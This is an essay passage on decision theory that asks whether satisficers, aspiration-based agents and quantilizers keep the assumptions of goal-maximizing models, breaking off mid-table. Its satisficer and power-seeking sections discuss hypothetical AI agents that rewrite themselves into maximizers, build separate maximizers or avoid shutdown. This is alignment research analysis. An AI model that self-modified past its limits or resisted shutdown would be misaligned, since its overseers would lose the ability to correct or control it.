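# Do Alternatives to Goal-Maximizing Agent Models Keep the Assumptions They Reject?

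## What does it mean to model an agent as maximizing a goal?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers share its standard model, which treats an agent as ranking every possible outcome and choosing the action it expects to do best by that ranking. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, also use the model to predict how a very capable machine would behave. Many of the field's worries are about a machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal to an extreme.

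Several proposals reject all or part of the goal-maximizing model. Some describe agents that settle for a good enough option, or that choose at random among fairly good ones. Others describe agents that cannot compare every pair of options, agents whose training leaves them with many values tied to particular situations, and agents with no lasting goals. One reply to all of these proposals is that the agents they describe are still maximizers, since one can always find some goal that each of them maximizes. How much this reply matters depends on what "maximizing a goal" means.

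### From a ranking to a number

An agent is anything that chooses between actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is mainly concerned with people, while AI researchers also call programs agents. An outcome is a way things might turn out. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To prefer one outcome or lottery to another is to rank it higher. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

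The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ordering doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, and adjusting the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. She might reach that point when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must then count as 3/4, because the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

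Now suppose a travel agent offers her either Bangkok for certain or a draw with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. The draw is worth 0.6, less than Bangkok's 0.75, so an expected utility maximizer takes Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 80%, she should take the draw. The scale is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, the 60% draw is worth 3.4 against Bangkok's 4, so she should still take Bangkok. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman insists in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that utility marks a place in a ranking, and that nobody seeks or accumulates it.

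In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which rankings of lotteries allow this treatment. They need four conditions, the axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
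- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing into both.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. People balk at this, although, as the encyclopedia points out, they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The economist Maurice Allais devised a harder challenge to independence in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure $2,400. Then the 66 tickets become worthless under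 both options, leaving a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Now many people choose the $2,500.

No utility function fits both choices. If u is utility, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse. So the theorem does not cover some ordinary, thoughtful people. It also does not show whether they lose anything by breaking an axiom.

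### Describing choices from outside, computing inside

The theorem starts with an agent's preferences and derives a utility function that summarizes them. So "this agent has a utility function" can mean either that the function describes the agent's choices from the outside, or that something inside the agent computes with the function and acts on the result.

Economists have mostly accepted the outside reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends it against most philosophers, who take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. She argues partly that a theory that leaves the causes of choice unspecified can cover more cases, since people choose by habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and researchers have fitted the same mathematics to rats and pigeons. She also doubts that the preferences in decision theory are mental states people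 have. The theory needs a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate, whereas we ordinarily explain that someone drank the coffee because they wanted coffee.

Hausman disagrees, because someone who prefers x to y may still pick y if they wrongly believe that x is not on offer, and then the choice does not reflect the preference. But even his view is much weaker than the inside reading. A shopper can prefer a banana to an apple, and take the banana for that reason, without having any number in mind. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people in general need only act as if they maximize expected utility.

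The inside reading is literally true of some machines. A chess program that scores positions and plays the highest-scoring move contains its utility function, and a programmer can point to it in the code. Nobody wrote such a function into a trained language model, so researchers have to look for something like one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) offers one account of what to look for. It treats a goal as an internal representation that steers behaviour and combines with other goals, as "run the Boston marathon" combines with "avoid injury".

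In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move step by step through small grid mazes to a goal square. They compared its steps with the best route and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's own position and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered. The researchers argue that behaviour alone would not have been enough evidence, since a model may miss a goal because it lacks the skill, or behave well because that happens to serve some other goal. The map and plans still fall well short of a utility function, because they don't rank outcomes, and the prompt had told the model where to go.

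The two readings also have different implications for the axioms. If preferring an option just means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, because an agent facing two options has to end up with one of them. If preferring an option means judging it better, completeness is a substantive requirement that many people don't meet.

### Five assumptions

The full model of a goal-maximizing agent has five assumptions, and an agent can violate any one of them. The first is completeness, which is one of the theorem's four axioms. The second is consistency, which combines the other three axioms. The remaining three assumptions come from outside the theorem. Hausman lists some of them among the things economists assume without stating, such as that preferences are stable and that people choose whatever they rank highest.

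1. The goal is fixed. Someone whose wants change after a brain injury does not have a fixed goal, and neither does someone who gives in to a blackmailer's demand to care about different things. Both cases come from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, whose blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time.

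2. Any two outcomes can be compared. Ask an official whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. She may have no preference and yet not be indifferent, in the sense that adding a small bonus to one side would not settle the matter for her.

3. Preferences are consistent. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley because she prefers it, and $50 to return to San Francisco because she prefers that to Berkeley. She is back where she began with $150 less. The people who make Allais's pair of choices are inconsistent in a milder way.

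4. Value lies in outcomes. The assumption has content when "outcome" means the state in which the world ends up. Ngo passes on the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that the rest had gone before. The final state could be the same either way. What she cares about is the whole course of events.

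5. The agent picks the best option. In one of Arghal and colleagues' mazes an earlier version had a locked door and a key. They took the door away, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not the best available, 75% went towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so it can't simply have been lost.

We could easily preserve the last assumption by supposing that the key was also one of the model's goals, since the detour would then have been the best option. The problem is that we could preserve it for every agent on the list by adding a goal in the same way.

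### The twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah states the rescue in its general form. He criticizes a common argument in AI alignment that a machine far more intelligent than people would notice any inconsistency in its own choices that people could notice, so it would look consistent to us, and we should therefore model it as an expected utility maximizer. Many people in the field regard such maximizers as dangerous. Shah thinks the danger comes instead from machines that pursue goals, and that the theorems do not show that an intelligent machine must pursue goals.

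The construction takes one line. Call everything that has happened so far the history, h, and call the rule that fixes what the agent does after each history its policy. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot jerks its arm left or right every second according to a list of random numbers, and a utility function U awards one point for each jerk that matches the list. After ten seconds the robot has all ten possible points, and any other sequence of jerks would have earned fewer, so the robot perfectly maximizes U. U must also award 0 for every step after the first departure from the list. Otherwise the robot might score higher by giving up a point now to extend its life and earn more later. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed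 behavior*, extends the idea to every object in the universe. Even a stone maximizes the function that awards 1 to what it actually brings about and 0 to anything else.

None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of their axioms concern lotteries, and Shah's construction involves no probabilities. The remaining requirement is that histories be ranked transitively, and an observer who sees only one history can always meet it by ranking that history highest.

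Even the $150 traveller can be modelled as consistent. Ngo notes that if outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may simply prefer histories that include a round trip. Restricting outcomes to states of the world at an instant doesn't help much, because the San Francisco she returns to is slightly different, and she is older. That restriction also rules out sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody will read every year for a thousand years. Ngo has since added a note expressing doubt about the post's exact definitions, but stands by its general argument.

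Hausman describes the same escape for a man who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If we split x into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z", his preferences are no longer circular. To block this move, Hausman uses the philosopher John Broome's rule that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The rule works, but it requires someone to say which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't specify that.

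Because the description always fits, saying that the robot maximizes some utility function rules out no behavior. Ten seconds of left and right jerks can form 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible sequences, and each has its own U. Writing down the correct U requires already knowing every jerk, so U cannot be used to predict one. By contrast, the claim that a mouse in a maze maximizes the cheese it gets rules out most routes, and it still gives a forecast when someone moves the cheese.

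Fernandez grants that every object maximizes some function, but argues that only some objects are worth modelling that way, and that these are the ones whose behaviour will look goal-directed. Other researchers have tried to turn this distinction into a measurement. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it is optimizing for that goal helps predict what it does.

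They find that the score is unreliable in edge cases. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for the mouse, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. It is also hard to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as finding this cheese rather than any cheese. They conclude that such scores reflect how well a formal model fits a system, and are not an objective property of the system. That seems right, but a model that fits badly can still be rejected in favor of one that fits well, which is not true of U.

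### Rewriting rules as goals

Moral philosophers have studied this issue under the name of consequentializing. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right when, and because, no available alternative has a better outcome. Many people instead believe in rules, for example that one must keep promises even when breaking them would do a little more good. Consequentializing such a theory means finding a ranking of outcomes on which consequentialism agrees with the theory about every act.

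The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows how to turn rules into a ranking of outcomes by placing the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden acts. A theory on which God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments then becomes one that ranks outcomes where the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes where the agent doesn't. Some rules require a separate ranking for each agent. Suppose that Abe must not break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A single ranking for everyone gives the wrong answer, because two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe needs his own ranking in which his broken promise counts for more than theirs. The method fails if a theory holds that act A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, because no transitive ranking of outcomes can reproduce that theory.

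The main objection is that the rewritten theory reverses the order of explanation. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made versions of it before the Second World War, arguing that if a broken promise is a bad thing to have in the world, that is because breaking promises is wrong, so its badness cannot be what makes it wrong. Some consequentialists answer that their opponents are the ones who reverse the order, because to act is always to try to make the world go some way, and reasons for acting therefore come from reasons for wanting it to go that way. The objection doesn't apply to those who don't claim that the ranking explains anything. Seth Lazar, for example, rewrites rules as rankings only to apply decision theory to them when the facts are uncertain.

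The same recipe can also rewrite any theory in the terms of any other. For example, one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much happiness as possible, by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it produces the most happiness. So the fact that rule-following can be rewritten as maximizing is no evidence that rule-followers are really maximizers.

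The rewriting can even go wrong in practice. S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions a ban on lying recast as an infinite disvalue that the agent places on her own lies. Someone who just follows the rule doesn't lie, and otherwise acts normally. An agent who calculated with an infinite penalty would find any action with the slightest chance of leading to a later lie infinitely bad, so she would struggle to do even ordinary things. She would also violate continuity, since no chance of a lie would be small enough to be worth taking. The two agents behave the same when the only question is whether to tell a particular lie now, so telling them apart requires looking at how they decide or at an unusual case.

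### Three ways to inherit an assumption

An alternative to the maximizing model can therefore hold on to one of the five assumptions in three different ways.

An assumption is kept by redescription when it holds only because someone can write down a utility function that fits the behaviour. This is how "the agent picks the best option" holds for the twitching robot and "value lies in outcomes" holds for the commandment-keeper.

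A goal is kept as a working part when it is built into the agent's mechanism. An agent that chooses at random from the top tenth of its options doesn't try to pick the best one, but it still needs a score to identify the top tenth. Removing the score would stop the agent from working, and changing the score would change what it does. We can check this in a program that people wrote by reading its design. Checking it in a trained model takes the kind of internal evidence that Arghal and colleagues collected, and preferably experiments that alter what they found and test whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

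An assumption is regained over time when it is absent at first and returns through a process such as further training, bargaining, reflection or self-modification. For example, Ngo expects very capable machines to protect their goals from change, even though no theorem requires a fixed goal, because the better a machine is at getting what it currently wants, the more it stands to lose by wanting something else. Katja Grace makes a broader claim of this type in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that the coherence arguments still describe a pressure on agents to pursue goals.

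The charge that a new kind of agent is "really" a maximizer because its behavior can be redescribed that way is equally true of a stone, and no experiment or change to the design could make it false. The other two charges could be false. One would be false if the agent worked well when built without a score, and the other if its goals were still as changeable after another year of training.

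## Does settling for "good enough" avoid maximization?

The economist Herbert Simon proposed one of the earliest rivals to the maximizing model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wrote that there was no evidence that people do, or could do, the calculations the maximizing model requires when a choice is at all complicated. His chooser instead looks at options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. In a sequel the next year he used the word "satisfice" for this, and researchers now call such an agent a satisficer.

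Simon's main example is a house seller whose aspiration level, the price she regards as acceptable, is $15,000. Any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even though both are acceptable. Simon's answer to this objection is that she may never have both offers at once, because they come one after another and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. Her aspiration level also rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who starts with too high a level will usually still sell eventually.

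The method saves an enormous amount of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each side can go in about 10^24 ways. Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, whether or not it was the best move, and in two test positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

He also worked out where the seller should set her bar to maximize the expected price. Each day's bar should equal the price she can expect if she waits and sets her later bars correctly. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000, and she must sell by the third day. On day three she takes whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average, so on day two she should refuse anything less than $16,000. Waiting for day two is then worth $17,000 on average, so that is the right bar for day one. A seller who sets her bar this way is still maximizing, even though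 she uses a threshold. But she needs to know the odds of every future offer, and real sellers don't. According to Simon, they start with a high bar and adjust it as offers come in.

### Counting the cost of looking

It is tempting to say that the ordinary seller is maximizing too, once we count the time and trouble of looking further. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), argues that she isn't, because the two kinds of chooser stop for different reasons. Imagine a diner moving along a cafeteria line in search of a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. If she is a satisficer, she takes the first meal that she judges adequate. If she is an optimizer who counts the cost of searching, she stops when

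P × U − C < 0,

where P is the chance that looking further will turn up something better, U is the utility of finding it, and C is the cost of looking. She could end up with the same tray either way. But the satisficer only has to judge the meal in front of her, while the optimizer has to estimate the odds on meals she hasn't seen. Schmidtz concludes that neither rule reduces to the other.

He seems right about this, and one of his examples gives a further reason. Finding the best toothpaste is a waste of time, but so is finding the exact moment when looking further stops being worthwhile, so at some stage the shopper has to make do with a rough idea of when to stop. Some people follow the simpler rule literally. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he once listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had 85% of them. The first house he saw scored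 85%, and he bought it and stayed.

Schmidtz does not think that settling for less is rational in itself. The philosopher Michael Slote had argued that a seller may reasonably take a good offer even when they would lose nothing by waiting a few days for a higher one. Schmidtz asks what happens if two satisfactory offers, of $200,000 and $210,000, arrive together. The seller can't justify taking the lower one by calling it satisfactory, since the higher one is too. Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes sense because it leaves time and energy for other things, and that it should be judged by how well one's life goes as a whole. At that level, he thinks a rational person does optimize.

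So Schmidtz moves maximization up a level, but he admits that there may be nothing to maximize at that level. He borrows John Pollock's example of an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whatever day the immortal chooses to drink it, the next would have been better, so he has to pick a day more or less arbitrarily. A person torn between pacifism and patriotism may also have no option that is best all things considered.

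### Two ways to be content with nine paperclips

A program might be able to rewrite its decision rules completely, while people have only limited control over theirs, so AI alignment researchers want a definition of a satisficer precise enough to predict what it would do with that power. Their stock example of a pointless goal is making paperclips. Let U be the number of paperclips, E the expected value, and 9 the target. We can write "content with 9" as a formula in two natural ways.

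The first agent accepts any option whose expected utility, E[U], is at least 9. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) defines a satisficer this way. If the agent sees a 90% chance that it has made ten paperclips and a 10% chance that it has made none, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it can stop.

The other agent maximizes E[min(U, 9)], where min(U, 9) is the smaller of U and 9, so a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it.

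A commenter on Armstrong's post found a gamble on which the two agents differ. It has a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected number of paperclips is 10^-100 × 10^101 = 10, so the first agent accepts, although it will almost certainly get nothing. The agent with the capped score has an expected score of 9 × 10^-100 from the gamble, so it would much rather make nine paperclips.

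The cap limits how many paperclips the agent wants, but it doesn't limit how hard the agent works to be sure it has them. If the agent is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, its expected score is only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It can raise that score by becoming 99% sure, then 99.9% sure, and so on for as long as any doubt remains. Armstrong describes it as obsessively counting the paperclips it already has.

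This second agent is an expected utility maximizer whose utility function has a ceiling. Another commenter suggested scoring 1 if the number of paperclips passes the target and 0 if it doesn't. An agent scored this way is also a maximizer, because it maximizes the probability of passing the target. Since both agents are maximizers from the start, neither could become one.

Armstrong's own satisficer is not a maximizer, but his definition doesn't determine which option the agent takes when several meet the threshold. For example, the agent is indifferent between twenty paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomical number. Simon's seller doesn't have this problem because offers reach her one after another, but a program that can consider thousands of plans at once needs a tie-breaker.

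### An easy way to reach the target

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has a simple way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. A U-maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected U. A U-satisficer sometimes doesn't. So, leaving aside cases where others punish maximizers for being maximizers,

E[U, if the agent is a maximizer] ≥ E[U, if the agent is a satisficer].

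Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy for reaching its target. It could carry out the strategy itself, but turning itself into a maximizer might be an easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone has programmed them extremely well to avoid this kind of move. That programming would also have to stop them from building separate maximizers. As commenters pointed out, a satisficer could build one without changing its own code, and the new machine might keep running after the satisficer had reached its target.

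The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is at least as good for U, but not that a satisficer would ever need to become one. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where one would. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

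Sally knows she won't be able to turn down the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected number of paperclips is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. So she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, because she will then hold out for the 10, and her expectation becomes ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

The example depends on Sally making each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole plan before the coin toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to change her own code. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. It does in this game, but another commenter observed that when several plans meet the target, a satisficer that commits to plans can still choose among them by its old tie-breaking rule, which a maximizer can't do.

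The example also depends on Sally's target. She has to rewrite herself only if it is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. At 8.5 she is satisfied as she is, and at 9.5 becoming a maximizer doesn't get her there.

More generally, the argument is weak because it requires that the satisficer has not yet met its target. One commenter asked why an agent that already expected enough would bother to change. The reply was that an agent content to stay as it was forever would never get anything done. That is true of an agent that is satisfied before it starts, but not of one that expects to reach its target through ordinary work. For the second kind of agent, rewriting itself is one acceptable option among others, and the threshold gives it no reason to choose that one. If it searches as Simon's chooser does, whether it rewrites itself depends on how early that option comes up. Armstrong's point that rewriting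 may be simple is a reason to think it would come up early. Still, this supports only the weaker claim that satisficers "might well become maximisers", which would be a more accurate title.

Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target forever doesn't help. Once it reached the target, it could guarantee success by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower its expected utility.

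Another objection in the comments is that Armstrong built the result into his definition. He gave the agent a utility function that always rewards more paperclips, then added contentment as an outside restriction. An agent that can remove the restriction will do so. The commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but is bound by laws he can exempt himself from at will. If contentment were part of what the agent wanted, so that its utility stopped rising at 9 expected paperclips, it would be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer. They eventually agreed that they were using "satisficer" to mean different things.

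### A target with a ceiling

Armstrong's argument works because the target sets a minimum but no maximum, so a maximizer can reach 9 if anything can. The same commenter suggested an agent that scores 1 if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would have reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer would make far too many paperclips.

Armstrong was wrong to dismiss this too as a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Having no paperclips for certain and having 20 for certain both score 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 10 and scores 1. An expected utility maximizer never likes a lottery better than every prize in it, so this agent violates the independence axiom, and no utility function over numbers of paperclips can describe it.

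Armstrong later described an agent that wants its expected utility to fall inside an interval. Suppose Sally, on the game show, wants an expected 8.6 to 8.9 paperclips. Always accepting the 9 gives her 8.5 and always refusing it gives her 9, but refusing it half the time gives her 8.75. Becoming a maximizer would make her miss her target. But the upper limit doesn't make her careful. If her interval ran from 9 to 11, she could still accept the gamble with a 10^-100 chance of success.

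In the SatisfIA project, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have developed working algorithms that use targets like these, which they call aspirations. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the basic version, in which the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity exactly equal to a given number.

A crude way to do this is to toss a weighted coin between the plan that maximizes the quantity and the plan that minimizes it. The team points out that if someone asked such an agent to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature, it might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

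Their algorithm chooses less extreme actions. Before it starts, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could get from each state and after each action. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of two, that lets it hit its aspiration on average. After seeing the result, it sets a new aspiration for the rest of the task.

In the team's example, an agent at home wants 2.5 apples. The market sells them in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. Walking always works, so it yields between 3 and 6 apples. Public transport gets the agent there before closing time only two times in three, so it yields between 2 and 4 on average. Staying at home yields none. If the agent chooses between walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, which yields 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

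If the agent takes public transport, it can expect between 2 and 4 apples, and its aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If it gets to the market in time, it therefore aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Because it sometimes arrives too late, it expects 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples overall. On any particular day it comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, but Heitzig and his colleagues prove that the average always matches the aspiration, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration was feasible at the start.

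*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration is then a region, such as "ten apples or oranges in total, for at most a euro each." The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. Many actions will usually meet the aspiration, and the designers can use that freedom to make the agent more cautious. For example, it could favor actions close to what a person would do, or avoid situations where a malfunction would let it throw its surroundings into disorder. The researchers advise against maximizing these safety measures too, and prefer a partly random choice that favors safer actions.

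They also describe the opposite of the change Armstrong feared. An agent told to get an expected total of at least a given amount starts as a satisficer, and maximizing is acceptable to it. But as the task proceeds, the algorithm can narrow the acceptable range until its top falls below the most the agent could still get, and from then on maximizing is no longer acceptable.

These designs still involve a good deal of maximization. With one quantity, the agent has to calculate the plans that maximize and minimize it to know what is feasible, even though it need not follow either. Dima and colleagues also expect that an agent with a maximizing goal might assign aspirations as subtasks, much as Schmidtz's optimizer satisfices when choosing toothpaste.

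Their guarantee holds for a finite environment in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. In numerical experiments on small random environments, the number of rounds the algorithm took to find the plans it needs seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. These experiments measured computing time and don't show how safe such an agent would be if its model of the world were wrong. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the project as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

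### Do satisficers seek power?

Even without self-modification, maximizers raise another worry, because an agent will usually do better at getting whatever it wants if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, then showed that optimal choice isn't necessary. In a post about the paper, Turner says the theorems cover satisficers, agents that minimize expected utility, and some agents that sample at random from the better options.

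Turner's satisficer chooses with equal probability among all the options that reach its threshold. A small example shows why this doesn't help. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, one of which is being shut down, while the other two require staying on. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in six ways, and a maximizer stays on in four.

A satisficer with a threshold of 5 finds shutdown acceptable in four of the six cases, and in those it chooses between shutdown and the other acceptable outcome with equal probability. In the remaining two cases it always stays on. Its average chance of staying on is (4 × ½ + 2 × 1) / 6 = 2/3, the same as the maximizer's. With a threshold of 0, the chance is also 2/3.

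Turner argues that an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown depends on whether it is retargetable, meaning that changing its utility function changes which outcome it brings about. If most of the outcomes it could bring about require it to stay on, then most ways of assigning utilities to those outcomes will lead it to stay on. The same reasoning applies to an agent that aims to keep its expected utility within an interval, as long as its choices depend only on expected utility.

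Simon's satisficer can avoid this problem, because its choices also depend on the order in which it considers outcomes. Suppose it always considers shutdown first and takes the first acceptable outcome. With a threshold of 5, it now shuts down in four of the six cases, and with a threshold of 0 it shuts down in all six, so lowering the threshold does make this agent easier to switch off. The extra safety criteria in the aspiration-based designs could have a similar effect, if they favor harmless actions whatever the utility function is.

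The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts that this kind of counting reveals much about real machines. An agent acts on the values it has, whereas the counting considers how it would act if those values were shuffled. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. In the three-outcome example, replacing shutdown with ten ways of counting sheep cuts the average chance of ending up anywhere else from 2/3 to 1/6. If agents would behave this way, the danger is easy to remove. If a clever agent would instead see that all those states are much like being shut down, then counting states is a poor guide to its behavior.

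Thorstad adds that "power" in these theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent could want that in order to save the whales, so wanting it falls far short of showing that the agent would disempower humanity. His target is the 2021 theorem, but he expects his criticisms to apply to its extensions, and they do apply to satisficers. The criticisms make it hard to use the theorems to predict what a particular machine will do, but they don't restore any advantage to Turner's satisficer, which is as likely as a maximizer to stay on, however one counts the outcomes.

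### Which assumptions satisficers keep

Simon's chooser departs furthest from the maximizing model. Its aspiration level changes with experience, so its goal isn't entirely fixed, and Simon adds that it may not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. It also doesn't have to compare every pair of options. Someone looking for a job can set separate minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary would make up for bad weather. The aspiration-based agents of Dima and colleagues don't have to compare every pair of options either, but their initial goal is fixed. The paperclip satisficers have a fixed goal and measure everything on a single scale.

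Whether an agent is consistent depends on how its formula defines "good enough". The agent that maximizes E[min(U, 9)] satisfies all the axioms, but the one that accepts any option whose E[U] is at least 9 violates independence, as the interval agent does. It is indifferent between 9 paperclips and 20, but adding to each a 50% chance of getting nothing instead lowers the expected values to 4.5 and 10, and only the second is acceptable.

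All of these approaches keep the assumption that value lies in outcomes, and they depend on it. They can't define "good enough" without some way to judge outcomes, such as a price, a count of paperclips or a list of features. The aspiration-based designs are a partial exception when they also consider how far the agent's behavior departs from a person's.

Only the capped agent still works by picking the best option. One can describe the others as maximizing something, but only in the sense that the twitching robot does. Armstrong's satisficer may eventually start picking the best option if it can rewrite itself and has no other way to reach its target. When it can reach the target in several ways, its safety depends on which one it takes, and the threshold doesn't determine that.

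## Do quantilizers give up the goal or only the search for the best action?

In *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It chooses at random from the best fraction of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer has to supply a base distribution, which gives every action a probability, along with a utility function U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution might be how often people doing the task take each action. The quantilizer then chooses in four steps:

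1. It calculates the expected utility of each action.
2. It sorts the actions from highest to lowest.
3. It goes down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until they reach q. If the last action takes the total past q, only part of its probability counts.
4. It draws one action from this top part. Each action's chance is the probability counted in step 3, divided by q so that the chances add up to 1.

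Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that uses their actions as its base draws from the best quarter of them, so it makes coffee every time (if U scores the attempts correctly) and does so in a way a person might have. If the base were random motor commands, q would have to be extremely small, because almost none of those commands would make coffee.

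With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

### Why the expected cost stays bounded

Taylor was worried about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The robot's utility function U might count cups of coffee but leave out harm to the cat asleep on the counter. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that U leaves out, and assume it is never negative. The designers don't know this cost function, or they would have included it in U.

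Taylor showed that the quantilizer limits the cost anyway. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the argument. Write D(a) for an action's probability under the base and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Step 4 divides by q and does nothing else that could raise a probability, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

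expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

This is true of every non-negative cost function, including ones that nobody has thought of.

In this example, 1,000 equally likely actions score from 1 to 1,000. The highest-scoring action does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the others do none. The table shows the results for different values of q.

| Agent | Expected score | Expected cost | Score minus cost |
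|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
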